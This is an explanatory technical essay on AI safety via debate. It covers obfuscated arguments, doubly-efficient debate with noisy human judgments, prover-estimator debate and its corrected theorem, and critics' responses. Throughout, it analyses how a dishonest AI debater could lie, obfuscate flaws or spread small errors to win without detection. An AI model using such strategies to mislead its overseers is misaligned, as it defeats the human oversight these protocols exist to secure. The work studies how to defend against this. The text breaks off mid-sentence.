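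*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives a theoretical reply based on the extended Church-Turing thesis, the claim that a standard computer can imitate any other computation with at most a polynomial slowdown. If human judgment and a model's intuition are both computations, then there should be a version of the model's reasoning in steps that people can judge, and it should be at most polynomially longer. The paper concedes that "polynomially longer" can still be far too long. If a model takes a million steps, and each expands into a million steps that a person can judge, the full argument has a trillion steps.

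In a recursive debate, Alice writes down her million steps, Bob disputes one, and she expands only that one, for a total of two million steps instead of a trillion. This helps only if Bob knows which step to dispute. If some of Alice's steps are answers that neither debater can verify, she can obfuscate again.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that when debaters have limited computing power, debate can essentially be trusted only on questions in a class called MA. These are questions with a polynomial-length proof that a judge who may toss coins can check. MA resembles NP, so this result is much weaker than the PSPACE and NEXP results for debaters with unlimited computing power.

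The simplest response is to restrict debate to questions whose arguments are short enough for the debaters to find any flaw, or sturdy enough that a few flaws don't matter. Barnes and Christiano thought many important decisions couldn't meet either requirement. For these decisions, developers would need to identify a special class of arguments whose flaws debaters can reliably find, or have some other reason to trust what a model has learned from data.

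Michael and colleagues suggest letting judges report low confidence when a debate doesn't help them. In the worst case, a judge could rule only when one side has given positive proof. This protects the judge from some confident mistakes, but it gives up much of debate's appeal, since a claim no longer gains support just because a capable opponent failed to refute it.

Recent training and optimization experiments have mostly used checkable questions. Kenton and colleagues used mathematics problems with known answers. In 2026, *debate with self play best of n optimization* reported higher accuracy on programming tasks, abstract puzzles and formal proofs, and named harder-to-verify settings as the next step. These experiments can show whether debate improves answers that someone can check, but they don't test whether it can draw out knowledge that no checkable argument supports.

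### How well do people and models split questions?

There is little evidence on this. The physics team drew up trees of claims but didn't report how often people found a good split. Its examples suggest that finding one is hard. In an unfinished argument about icebergs, the honest side would probably have lost if the debate had reached a particular claim. The honest side would have had to rebuild that part of the argument around all the forces on the iceberg, including its slight buoyancy in air.

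The story debates indirectly measure how well people find an argument that exists. In 46 percent of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater failed to use important evidence when it was needed, despite having full access to the story that contained it. Greater skill could reduce such failures, but it might not help with a subclaim that nobody can answer.

*Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) compared question splits written by AI models with reference splits that people had checked. Strong open models usually produced usable splits, while weaker ones were less dependable. The questions came with a known sequence of reasoning steps, so the result may not apply to questions where nobody knows the right split. Even good splits didn't fill gaps in the models' knowledge, but they helped identify when a model should answer "I don't know".

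## Can honesty win when the whole argument is written out?

An obfuscated argument works because Alice can make claims that neither debater can check. Doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2023, prevents this by having the debaters argue about a procedure that both can carry out from beginning to end. Alice writes down the result of every step, Bob points to one he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

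The name refers to two limits on effort. The judge must do much less work than the procedure takes, and the honest debater must be able to win with little more work than solving the problem alone would take. The dishonest debater may still use unlimited computing power, which the 2018 theorem allowed both sides.

### A review of caffeine studies

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine improves learning in college students. She gives the debaters a plan:

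1. Search for studies of caffeine and learning in college students.
2. Drop any study with clear methodological flaws, and keep only randomized trials that measured final exam performance after at least six weeks.
3. Combine the results with a standard statistical model.
4. Look for reasons why the results differ between studies.

Some of these steps are calculations. Others, such as deciding whether a study is clearly flawed, need human judgment, so the theorem treats them as questions to the oracle.

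Suppose the search finds 99 studies and, for now, that all readers agree about each of them. Alice works through the plan, writes down every result and concludes that caffeine helps, although the plan actually leads to the opposite conclusion. Bob works through the same plan, predicting what readers would say, and compares his record with hers. The two records first differ at study 41, which Alice calls sound. Since the earlier lines are the same, her entry can't follow from them. Bob points to it, the judge asks a reader about study 41, and Alice loses.

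She would have lost even with unlimited computing power. As in the circuit debate, an argument for a wrong conclusion always has at least one wrong line, and Bob finds the first one by doing the work himself.

For a procedure with T steps, this takes each honest debater O(T log T) time. The log T factor comes from keeping track of the debater's place in the record. With a million steps, honest play takes roughly 20 million basic operations. The judge reads the location Bob names and the few relevant lines there. It asks a person at most one question, whether the procedure has a thousand steps or a billion.

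Alice can't use her interval search for factors of RSA-2048. The judge couldn't check "this interval contains no factor" as a single step, and to support it she would have to write out up to 10³⁰⁸ divisions. She also can't choose the search over a better method, because everyone agrees on the procedure before the debate starts. If that procedure is the fast primality test, Bob runs it and wins.

The halving debate also becomes feasible under this length limit. At each split, Bob reruns the two halves in dispute, which takes T steps the first time, half as many the next, and so on, for a total of about 2T. In the 2018 theorem, honest play could take exponentially many steps because the computation itself could be that long.

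### Could the judge manage without Bob?

Checking a few of Alice's entries at random, without a second debater, would fail for some questions. Suppose the researcher asks whether the number of sound studies among the 99 is odd. One false entry changes the answer, and a judge who checks ten entries at random will miss it about nine times in ten, while Bob can point directly to it.

Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no protocol with a single debater can work for every computation that consults an oracle. As in the odd-or-even question, if the result depends on every answer, the judge has to check them all. Chen and colleagues do find protocols that work without Bob when a small fraction of wrong answers cannot change the result.

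Their objection that debate needs two equally able models is weaker here, because the theorem holds against an opponent of any strength as long as the honest debater can carry out the procedure.

### When Alice proposes the method

If the researcher has no plan, she could ask only whether caffeine improves learning and leave Alice to propose a plan, justify it step by step and then carry it out. The agreed procedure is then to check each line of the justification before executing the plan. Bob can object to a line in either the justification or the execution.

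The theorem also applies here, except that it now counts the honest debater's work only once a plan and its justification are available. This excludes the work of finding them, which may take much longer. For example, the protocol would let Alice defend the factors of RSA-2048 once she had them, but it wouldn't help her find them.

### When readers disagree

Real readers won't all agree on whether a study is flawed, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues use a random oracle, in which a reader chosen at random answers each question. If Alice could choose among the plausible answers, she could choose the convenient one every time, like the debater who reports 100 heads in 100 tosses. The protocol has her state a probability instead and leaves the choice to chance. At study 41, it goes like this:

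1. Alice says that 75 percent of readers would call the study clearly flawed.
2. Each debater picks a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two and drop any whole part. If Alice picks 0.62 and Bob picks 0.71, the sum is 1.33, which leaves 0.33.
3. If the result is at most 0.75, the debate continues as if a reader had called the study flawed, and Alice drops the study. Otherwise she keeps it.
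4. Bob can stop the debate if he thinks that 75 percent is wrong. The judge then puts the question to many readers. If the share who call the study flawed is close enough to 75 percent, Alice wins. If not, Bob wins.

If Bob never stops the debate, the plan's final result decides it, and no reader has to answer anything.

Neither side can rig the coin flip. As long as either Alice or Bob picks a number at random, the result is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever the other picks. Cross-examination keeps the numbers secret because a separate copy of each debater supplies them.

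A dishonest Bob might try stopping the debate whenever the coin flips favor Alice. This gains him little, because the judge's check will confirm an honest and accurate figure at least 49 times out of 50.

An honest Bob estimates each probability himself by predicting the answers of many readers, and stops if his estimate is too far from Alice's. He will almost certainly catch a large error, but he may let a very small one pass. Over thousands of steps, small errors could add up to a wrong conclusion, so the theorem needs another condition.

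### The K-Lipschitz condition

A procedure is K-Lipschitz if small shifts in human answers change its outcome by at most a factor of K. Suppose a different group of readers replaces the original one, and on every question the chance of a "yes" shifts by at most 1 percentage point. The chance that the whole procedure ends in "yes" may then shift by at most K points. In symbols, with M for the procedure, x for its input, z for a question to the readers, and O and O′ for the two groups:

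sup_x |P[M^O(x) = 1] − P[M^O′(x) = 1]| < K · sup_z |P[O(z) = 1] − P[O′(z) = 1]|

Here "sup" means the largest value over all inputs or questions.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast an average with an odd-or-even count. If the procedure picks one of the 99 studies at random and reports what a reader says about it, a shift of 1 point in every answer moves the result by at most 1 point, so K is 1. For the odd-or-even count, suppose readers who always gave the same answers now have a 1 percent chance of flipping each one. The chance that the final result flips rises from zero to about 43 percent. For smaller shifts, the result moves nearly 99 times as much as each answer, so K is about 99.

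Bob was most useful on the odd-or-even question when answers were exact, because he could find the one false entry that mattered. When answers are noisy, the protocol can't handle that question efficiently. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think this is a small loss, because a result that depends on tiny errors in human opinion means almost nothing even if someone computes it perfectly.

### What the theorem guarantees

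The theorem for noisy judgment applies to any K-Lipschitz procedure that reaches the right answer more than two-thirds of the time on its own. Under the debate protocol, an honest Alice with a correct answer wins at least 60 percent of debates (a completeness of 3/5), and a lying Alice wins at most 40 percent against an honest Bob (a soundness of 2/5). The protocol uses O(K²) human judgments.

These figures are close to one-half mainly because the procedure is unreliable to begin with. When the right answer is "yes", the proof starts from two-thirds, subtracts 1/150 for small errors in the stated probabilities, and multiplies by 49/50 twice to allow for unlucky samples. The result is about 0.63, which the theorem rounds down to 3/5. When the right answer is "no", the proof starts from one-third and adds 1/150 for errors in the stated probabilities and 3/50 for unlucky samples, which gives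 exactly 2/5.

If the honest side has a 0.6 probability of winning each debate, it will win a majority of 101 debates about 98 percent of the time. An honest Alice also earns on average at least 0.2 points more per debate than a lying one. That gap is large enough to train on, unlike the gap for an obfuscated argument.

| Version | Honest debater's time | Judge's time | Human judgments | Honest side wins |
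|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact answers, repeated halving | T log T | S log T | constant | always |
| Exact answers, written out | T log T | l log T | constant | always |
| Noisy answers, written out | K²T log T | K² + l log T | K² | at least 3/5 of the time |

In the table, S is the amount of memory the procedure uses and l is the length of a question to the oracle. The entries omit constant factors.

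The guarantee covers only the verdict. Holland and colleagues found that a correct verdict doesn't determine what else the transcript conveys, so developers have to judge separately whether the transcript is harmless.

### How many readers?

Instead of using debate, one could ask a reader about every step, which takes at most T judgments. Debate takes about K² judgments, so it saves human time only if K grows more slowly than √T. Every procedure meets the Lipschitz condition with K at about T or below, but a K near T would require about T² judgments, far more than checking every step.

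The O(K²) notation also leaves out a very large constant factor. When Bob stops the debate, the judge draws 192d² log 100 samples, where d is 150K. With K = 1 and natural logarithms, this is 192 × 22,500 × 4.6, or about 20 million human answers to a single question. The judge needs this many because it rejects Alice's figure if the sample differs from it by 1/(4d), which is about 0.17 percentage points. If she says 75 percent and the sample gives 75.2 percent, she loses.

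| Question about the 99 studies | K | Judge's tolerance, in percentage points | Human answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does a reader say about one study picked at random? | 1 | 0.17 | 20 million |
| Would most of the 99 get a "sound" verdict, if readers are almost evenly split on each? | about 8 | 0.02 | 1.3 billion |
| Is the number of "sound" verdicts odd? | about 99 | 0.002 | 195 billion |

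Asking one reader about each study would take 99 answers. The majority vote in the second row also shows how easily a procedure can reach the limit on K. When readers are almost evenly split, K grows in proportion to the square root of the number of studies, so adding studies never makes debate need fewer answers than asking about each one.

The constants are not optimised and are easy to improve. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error that is tighter than the one in the proof, reduces the 20 million to about 3.3 million. Setting d to 15K instead of 150K divides that by a hundred, to about 33,000. By the same proof, the honest side would still win at least 54 percent of debates, though a reliable verdict would take more repetitions. Even then, debate would save human time only on procedures with tens of thousands of judgments.

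The debaters' own work also grows. To state or check one probability, each honest debater predicts 192d² log(100T) answers. For K = 1 and a thousand steps, this is about 50 million predictions per step and 50 billion in total. The number grows with log T because a longer procedure gives the debaters more chances to make a bad estimate, so each estimate has to be more reliable.

Google DeepMind's *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* contains a version of the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean proof shows that the protocol gives the right verdict with the required probability, but it measures time only by counting questions to the oracle. It also takes the coin flips from an outside source instead of from the debaters. Its constants differ from those in the paper, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise trusting the Lean constants when in doubt.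 In the forum post *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, Irving (2023) called the theorem fairly simple and the paper "just a baby step".

### Predicting what people would say

The theorem assumes that the debaters can predict human judgment accurately on any question. With the paper's constants and K = 1, an honest Alice's figures have to be within about 0.08 percentage points of the truth. Suppose she sincerely says that 75 percent of readers would call study 41 flawed, and the true share is 76 percent. If Bob stops the debate there, she will almost certainly lose, even if her final answer is correct. If an honest Bob is one percentage point off, he will stop the debate at a step that Alice got right, and she will win.

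Errors like these are harder to fix than sampling error, which a debater can reduce by making more predictions. If the debater's picture of human readers is slightly wrong, more predictions will repeat the mistake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they may be overestimating the models. They leave open whether approximate predictions would be enough and what happens when the readers themselves are systematically wrong.

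Prediction matters even more after training. During training, people answer the judge's questions, so a debater can lose because of a bad prediction. Once the models are in use, they debate without people, and the developer trusts Alice's answer as long as Bob doesn't object. Nobody will notice if both models make the same mistake about what readers would say about study 41.

### The price of a complete argument

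The other requirement is a complete argument that people could check step by step, given enough time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of long legal contracts, where a misplaced comma can cost millions. People could in principle examine every passage, but a developer can't pay experts to read a whole contract for each training example. If raters' judgments were exact, the protocol would show a rater only a small number of sentences, however long the contract was.

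Other tasks are poorly suited to doubly-efficient debate. In their 2025 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues return to the system that submits a large change to a program. Under doubly-efficient debate, Alice would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism before Bob makes it. In a recursive debate, she would explain only the parts he disputes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call giving up recursion "a significant sacrifice".

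The debaters' work grows quickly with the level of detail. If each of a million steps expands into a million more, both debaters have to work through all trillion. The judge still checks only one step, so the debaters do almost all of the extra work.

Some questions may have no complete argument of a manageable length. A powerful model, like the one that learns to translate from untranslated text, might reach an answer quickly through a computation that has no short record people could follow. Li and colleagues therefore describe the protocol as provably correct only for "certain limited classes of problems".

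Obfuscated arguments also remain a problem outside these classes, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues listed them as future work in their conference slides. The 2023 paper raises the question of whether the honest debater can always have a computationally feasible strategy, even when nobody can write out the whole argument.

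## Can honesty win without locating the flaw?

Doubly-efficient debate avoids obfuscated arguments by giving up recursion. Prover-estimator debate keeps the recursion, but Bob no longer picks a subclaim to attack, which required him to know which one was false. He only estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true. Alice then has to find a wrong estimate and say whether it is too high or too low. If her argument has a flaw that neither debater can find, she doesn't know which of Bob's estimates is wrong either.

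*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) gives the example of a programmer who puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. The function is probably full of bugs, but the reviewer can't name one, and the programmer may not know where they are. The reviewer would lose under the older debate rules. The new rules let the reviewer give each part of the function a low probability of working, and the programmer then has to find a part where that probability is too low.

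The protocol is named after its two roles, prover (Alice) and estimator (Bob). Brown-Cohen and colleagues published it in June 2025 with an error in the main theorem. A corrected version with simpler rewards followed on July 23, 2026.

### One round in numbers

Suppose the debaters agree that a drug works if at least two of three large trials show that it does. All three trials show it, and Alice correctly says that the drug works. Bob is dishonest and puts the probability at 20 percent. The debate has three splits, and the stakes grow fourfold each round. The first round goes like this:

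1. Alice says that 20 percent is too low. She could also have said that it was too high or about right.
2. She splits her claim into three subclaims, one for each trial.
3. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim.
4. A random draw using Bob's probabilities makes each subclaim true or false. If at least two come out true, the result is 1. Otherwise it is 0.
5. Alice earns the result minus 0.2, multiplied by the stake for the round, which is 1/64. Had she said "too high", her reward would have the opposite sign, and "about right" would have earned her nothing. Bob loses whatever she gains.
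6. Alice picks one of the three subclaims. The next round is about Bob's probability for that subclaim, and the stake is 1/16.

Alice is betting that Bob will contradict himself. Suppose he gives each of the three trials a 40 percent chance of coming out true, independently of the others. The chance that at least two do is then about 35 percent, so she earns (0.35 − 0.20)/64 on average, or about 0.0024.

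Bob can avoid this loss by lying consistently. If he gives each trial 29 percent, his numbers imply 20 percent for the drug, and Alice earns nothing. But he then enters the next round with a larger error and a higher stake.

| Bob's probability for each trial | What it implies for the drug | Alice's average reward this round | Bob's error on the next claim | That error times the next stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
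| 29% | 20% | 0 | 0.71 | 0.045 |
| 40% | 35% | 0.0024 | 0.60 | 0.038 |
| 95% | 99% | 0.0124 | 0.05 | 0.003 |

After the third split, the judge rules directly on the last claim, and the stake is 1. If Alice said that Bob's estimate is too low and the judge finds the claim true, she earns the full size of his error. A copy of Alice that hasn't seen the debate supplies the evidence for this ruling. As in cross-examination, this stops her from fitting the evidence to what Bob said.

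Before the first round, a random draw also turns Bob's 20 percent into a yes or a no, and Alice earns a reward of 1/256 if it matches her answer. In this example, that adds about 0.0008 (0.2/256) on average.

### How far Bob can shrink his error

If Bob is lying, his best strategy is to spread the error across the subclaims, so that each estimate is almost right but together they still support his false estimate for the main claim. How well this works depends on the argument's stability.

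A split is ρ-stable if the error in the conclusion is never more than ρ times the largest error in the subclaims. Write z* for the correct answers to the subclaims, z for the answers drawn from Bob's probabilities, and M for the rule that combines them. The condition is:

|P[M(z) = 1] − M(z*)| ≤ ρ · max_i |P[z_i = 1] − z*_i|

Here P[z_i = 1] is the marginal probability of subclaim i, meaning the overall chance Bob gives it. The condition has to hold no matter how Bob makes his answers depend on one another.

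In their drug example, Brown-Cohen and colleagues find that ρ is 4 when two-thirds of the studies support the drug. Suppose 66 of 99 studies support it, and Bob's probability for each study is off by at most 1 percentage point. On average, a draw then gets at most 0.66 supporting studies wrong. Mistakes about the other 33 don't matter, because they only add to the majority. To overturn the majority, a draw has to get at least 17 supporting studies wrong. This can happen in at most 0.66/17 of draws, or 3.9 percent, because otherwise the average would be above 0.66. So an error of at most 1 point for each study becomes an error of at most 3.9 points in the conclusion. As the number of studies grows, the ratio between these two limits approaches two-thirds divided by one-sixth, which is 4.

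Bob can reach this limit by making his errors coincide. In 96.1 percent of draws, he gets every study right. In the other 3.9 percent, he marks 17 supporting studies, chosen at random, as failures. He then gets each study wrong only 1 percent of the time, yet the conclusion is wrong 3.9 percent of the time.

The stakes grow by a factor of ρ to offset this shrinking. Suppose Bob again starts at 20 percent for a true claim, every split has ρ = 4, and he cuts his error to a quarter each time, the largest cut he can make without contradicting himself.

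| Claim in dispute | Bob's probability | His error | Stake | Error times stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original claim | 20% | 0.80 | 1/64 | 0.0125 |
| After one split | 80% | 0.20 | 1/16 | 0.0125 |
| After two splits | 95% | 0.05 | 1/4 | 0.0125 |
| After three splits | 98.75% | 0.0125 | 1 | 0.0125 |

If Bob goes back to the truth in any round, his new estimates contradict the previous one, and Alice collects 0.0125. If he never does, the judge's ruling earns her the same amount.

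If Bob's first estimate is off by e, an honest Alice earns at least (1 − e)/ρ^(d+1) from the opening draw and e/ρ^d from the rest of the debate. Bob can reduce her opening reward by lying, but this increases her later reward by ρ times as much. His best choice is therefore e = 0, which leaves her with at least 1/ρ^(d+1).

### What an honest Alice has to know

Alice needs to know the truth about each subclaim, because she has to say which way Bob is wrong and continue with the subclaim where his error is largest. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this condition provability. A split is provable if one strategy within Alice's abilities answers the original question and every subclaim that can come up at any level, and supplies the right evidence at the bottom. The definition allows exceptions on a small share of questions.

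Provability only requires Alice to answer the subclaims that come up, not to write out the whole argument. This is how the protocol avoids the main drawback of doubly-efficient debate.

Stability is not enough without provability, as Irving explained in the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post. Standard algebraic methods can rewrite a question so that a huge number of values carry information about its answer. An argument built on these values would have so much spare evidence that a few errors couldn't overturn it. But if Alice can't work out the values, she can't tell when Bob is wrong about them.

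### Why Bob doesn't need to know the truth

An honest Bob may have no practical way to find out which of a dishonest Alice's subclaims are false, but he only needs to assign them probabilities that she can't tell from the truth.

Suppose Alice supports a false claim with ten subclaims. Nine are true and one is false, but neither debater has any idea which, as in the interval search for factors of RSA-2048. Bob gives each subclaim a 90 percent chance. All ten estimates are wrong in a sense, because the nine true subclaims should have gotten 100 percent and the false one zero. But Alice can't gain from this on average. If she picks a subclaim and says that 90 percent is too low, she gains 0.1 times the stake nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 times the stake the tenth time, which averages to zero. The average is also zero if she says 90 percent is too high.

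Bob's estimates must also be consistent with each other. He knows that the main claim is false, so he has put its probability at about zero. If he treated the ten subclaims as independent, 90 percent for each would imply a 35 percent chance that all ten are true, and Alice could gain by saying that his estimate for the main claim was too low. He avoids this by letting each estimate depend on the answers already drawn. Once one subclaim has come out false, he gives the rest 100 percent, and if the first nine have come out true, he gives the tenth zero.

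The proof makes this precise with tests. A test is a short computation that may use Alice's abilities. It takes a question, a set of answers to the subclaims and Bob's probabilities, and gives a score between −1 and 1. Bob's probabilities are indistinguishable from the truth, to within δ, if every test's average score on the true answers differs by less than δ from its average score on answers drawn from his probabilities.

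This limits what Alice can earn, because the formula for her reward is itself a test:

1. In any round, swapping the drawn answers for the true ones changes her average reward by less than δ.
2. With true answers, the subclaims combine to give the truth about the current claim. Alice is then betting on whether Bob's estimate for that claim is above or below the truth.
3. Swapping this truth for a draw from Bob's estimate again changes her average reward by less than δ.
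4. A draw from an estimate of 90 percent is 0.9 on average, so betting for or against it earns nothing.

Her average reward in each round is therefore less than 2δ, and her total from d splits is at most about 2dδ. She can also earn the opening reward, but a draw from Bob's first estimate matches her answer only about as often as her answer is correct.

To prove that such a Bob exists, Brown-Cohen and colleagues start with one who treats every combination of answers as equally likely. If some test can distinguish his probabilities from the truth, they shift the probabilities slightly to reduce the difference, then look for another test that can. This is a form of online gradient descent, a standard method of learning from one correction at a time, and a known bound limits the number of corrections it needs, however hard the subclaims are. The finished Bob applies the corrections in order,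 and each one may require Alice's abilities.

### The theorem and its costs

The theorem has two parts:

- **Completeness:** if an argument is provable and every split in it is ρ-stable, an honest Alice earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average against any Bob, however powerful.
- **Soundness:** for every Alice, there is a Bob who holds her average reward to P[correct]/ρ^(d+1) + η. He needs O(q·2^(3q)·n·d²/η²) calls to Alice's own abilities.

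Here P[correct] is the share of questions that Alice answers correctly, n is the length of a question in bits, and η is a margin that Bob can reduce by working harder.

With ρ = 4 and three splits, an honest Alice earns at least 1/256 per debate. An Alice who is always wrong earns at most η, so the gap between them is about 1/256 when η is tiny. With six splits, the gap is about 1/16,384, compared with 1/1,000,000 when Bob picks blindly among ten subclaims at each split.

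Random variation can hide even a gap of 1/256. In the last round, if Alice bets on a claim to which Bob has assigned a 50 percent probability, she wins or loses half a point. A developer would need about 65,000 such debates to reduce the typical random error in the average to half the gap.

Most lying will also be less blatant. An Alice who is wrong on one question in 20 can earn up to 0.95/256 + η, so η must be below 0.05/256 to ensure that she earns less than an honest Alice. The corrected paper therefore sets η at ε/ρ^(d+1), where ε is roughly the share of wrong answers that the developer will accept. Bob then has to do much more work, because the amount grows with 1/η².

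The factor 2^(3q) is the other large cost. There are 2^q ways for q subclaims to be true or false, and the construction gives each combination its own probability. For questions of 1,000 bits, with ρ = 4, three splits and ε = 0.05, the formula gives these figures before any constant factor:

| Subclaims per split (q) | 2^(3q) | Bob's calls to Alice's abilities | Parts in the whole argument (q³) |
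|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 512 | 4 × 10¹⁴ | 27 |
| 5 | 32,768 | 4 × 10¹⁶ | 125 |
| 10 | about 1 billion | 3 × 10²¹ | 1,000 |

Writing out arguments this small in full would take far less computation. More splits don't necessarily help either. With ρ = 4, each extra split multiplies Bob's computation by at least 16 and the size of the whole argument by q. His computation therefore grows more slowly than the argument only if each split has more than 16 subclaims. At q = 17, the factor 2^(3q) is already about 2 × 10¹⁵, and for the 99 studies it is about 10⁸⁹.

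These figures are upper limits from a proof, and a trained model may need much less. A person can give sensible probabilities for 99 studies without considering every combination of them. But the theorem doesn't show that Bob can succeed with less.

### What the theorem leaves to training

Bob can't be constructed this way in practice, because each correction compares his probabilities with the true answers, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that getting those answers would take exponential computing power. The theorem shows that a good enough Bob exists, but we would have to find him through training. *When Debate Fails*, by Guan and Hou, describes the first end-to-end attempt to train language models with the protocol.

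Bob's strategy is also fitted to one particular Alice. The guarantee is for a Stackelberg equilibrium with Alice as the leader, and the tests Bob must pass depend on how she plays. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend training that converges to such an equilibrium, which would probably mean giving Bob time to adapt each time Alice changes.

Bob must also be able to do what Alice can do. A commenter on the post asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the theorem assumes both debaters have the same abilities, as two copies of one model would.

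The guarantee holds on average over the questions used to construct Bob. On a single question, a lying Alice may correctly guess the direction of Bob's error and earn a large reward. Bob's estimates may also be poor on questions unlike those used to construct him. In 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues said they believed an average-case analysis was necessary. Li and colleagues have since found a different protocol with a worst-case guarantee for the same class of problems.

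### Why instability costs usefulness and not safety

Only the completeness half of the theorem requires provability and stability. The limit on a dishonest Alice's reward applies to any argument, however delicate or obscure. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore describe stability as a condition for usefulness, not for safety.

For example, suppose a claim is true only if all ten of its subclaims are, and all ten are. Alice is honest, Bob is not, and the stakes grow fourfold each round. Bob gives the claim a probability of zero. He then says that exactly one subclaim is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. These estimates are consistent with his zero, so Alice gains nothing in the first round. Bob now gives each subclaim a probability of 0.9, so his error on each is only 0.1.

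He can do the same at every split, cutting his error tenfold while the stake grows only fourfold. After three splits, he gives the last claim a probability of 99.9 percent. The judge finds it true, and Alice earns 0.001, about a quarter of the 1/256 that the theorem would have guaranteed her with a stable argument.

Bob's estimates match those an honest Bob would give against an obfuscated argument with ten subclaims at each split. The protocol gives Alice little reward in either case, so its rewards don't distinguish an honest but delicate argument from a dishonest one. A developer loses some correct answers but doesn't reward lies.

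A developer could set the stakes to grow tenfold instead, because a claim that needs all ten of its subclaims has ρ = 10. An honest Alice would then get her full guaranteed reward, but after three splits that reward would be only 1/10,000. Three splits into ten subclaims each produce 1,000 parts, so even picking one at random would have a higher chance, 1/1,000, of finding a single flaw.

In software, a stable argument might be a large set of tests. Bob may doubt that any one test shows much, but if enough of them pass, the code probably works even if a few of the tests are flawed. An argument that depends on every line of the code being right isn't stable in this way, because a single wrong line would make it fail.

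The 2025 paper suggests using Alice's average reward to check whether training has worked. With ρ = 4 and three splits, if Bob plays well, an average close to 1/256 means Alice is right on nearly all questions. A much lower average could mean that she is lying or that her honest arguments are too delicate. In that case the theorem gives no reason to trust her answers, and a developer who used them anyway would lose the safety benefit.

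### The error in the 2025 version

The 2025 version also required arguments to be stable, but it defined stability with conditional probabilities instead of marginal ones. A conditional probability is the chance Bob gives to a subclaim after seeing the answers drawn for earlier subclaims. The 2025 definition measured how far the conclusion could move if all of these probabilities were nearly right, whatever the earlier answers had been.

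The example of a majority of 66 studies shows why this fails. Suppose Bob is never off by more than 1 percentage point on any study, even after several others have come out wrong. The chance that 17 of the 66 come out wrong is then below one in 10¹⁸, so the argument is extremely stable by the old definition.

But a dishonest Bob can make 17 studies fail together in 3.9 percent of draws. In the other 96.1 percent, nothing fails, and every conditional probability that comes up is within 1 percentage point of the truth. His large errors appear only after a study has failed. Alice can challenge only the probabilities that come up in the actual draw, so she usually sees nothing worse than a 1-point error. The proof treated Bob as if he were nearly right after every possible draw, and wrongly concluded that an honest Alice would always come out ahead.

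Marginal probabilities fix this because they average over all the draws. A study that fails in 1 percent of draws has a marginal error of 1 percent, and Alice can challenge it whichever answers have been drawn.

Jiawei Li, Zhiyang Xun and Lijie Chen repaired the theorem, and later designed the worst-case protocol with Brown-Cohen. The repair increases the computation Bob needs but lets the stakes grow more slowly. Bob's computation had included a factor of 2^(2q), which is about a million at q = 10, and the corrected factor of 2^(3q) is about a billion. In the old theorem, the stakes grew each round by a factor of 8/ε, where ε was the largest error that Alice would ignore. With ε = 0.1, they grew 80-fold each round, and the guaranteed reward after three splits was about one in 41 million.

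### Does the result change the case against debate?

Beth Barnes, who had described obfuscated arguments with Christiano in 2020, commented on the post soon after it appeared. She was impressed by the mathematics but thought it shouldn't greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that split questions up. She also found the paper's title "a bit misleading". Irving replied, "I agree with this!" According to the post itself, the paper didn't settle whether most questions have stable arguments in practice.

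Jacob Pfau, who worked on the 2025 safety case sketch, asked Barnes to explain. He thought the paper would teach many people an important point, that obfuscated arguments threaten only completeness. He also wondered whether her concern was that a proof that a small enough Bob exists is too weak to matter in practice.

Barnes answered that she had always seen the problem as one of completeness, since a judge can get soundness just by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. She didn't think the new protocol solved the examples from the original 2020 post.

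This objection still applies to the corrected theorem. Prover-estimator debate rewards an honest Alice whose argument is stable and lets Bob defend himself without finding a flaw, so it does more than ignore suspicious arguments. But it would give little reward for the long, fragile arguments that honest debaters used in the physics debates.

One of Barnes's criticisms was specific to the 2025 definition, which, as she understood it, required the error in a conclusion to be smaller than the largest error in its parts. This ruled out any argument in which errors build up, including a proof that needs every step to be right. The corrected version allows ρ above 1, so it no longer excludes these arguments, but a large ρ makes the guaranteed reward very small.

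Barnes saw two ways debate might still overcome the problem. One is that obfuscation may be rare. Her method for building an obfuscated argument for any claim might not work against debaters with realistic knowledge, and the honest side in the physics debates might have done better with several independent lines of evidence.

The other is a protocol that can detect whether the debaters would know where to look for a flaw if an argument had one. They would know in a proof about the fast primality test, but not in the search for factors. Prover-estimator debate doesn't separate these cases, because it depends on how stable an argument is.

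Barnes and Irving agreed that more experiments were needed. Irving said that the experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect obfuscated arguments, and that his team hoped to run more debates with people and build datasets to look for the problem. Barnes wanted well-informed, well-trained judges who engage deeply with each question. She also wanted researchers to keep the physics team's high standard of reliability. She argued that looking for small differences takes many examples, which pushes researchers towards shallow, low-effort ones.

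## How much error in its parts must an argument survive?

An honest Alice can count on her reward in prover-estimator debate only if her argument is stable. The corrected theorem measures this stability with a number, ρ. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also show that ρ equals fractional block sensitivity, a quantity from the theory of how many queries an algorithm needs. In 2026, Li and colleagues used this link to design a simpler protocol for the same class of problems, and proved a limit on how much any later protocol could improve on it.

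### Finding the weak points of an argument

Suppose again that Alice says 66 of the 99 studies support the drug. If 17 of those 66 entries are false, only 49 studies support it and her conclusion is wrong. A set of subclaims is a sensitive block if reversing all of its answers would reverse the conclusion. Any 17 of Alice's 66 studies form a sensitive block, and no set with fewer than 17 of them does.

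To find the fractional block sensitivity, give each subclaim a weight so that every sensitive block has a total weight of at least 1, and keep the sum of all the weights as small as possible. The smallest possible sum is the fractional block sensitivity. This is a linear program, a problem of making a sum as small or as large as possible under limits that are also sums. With t_i for the weight of subclaim i, it is:

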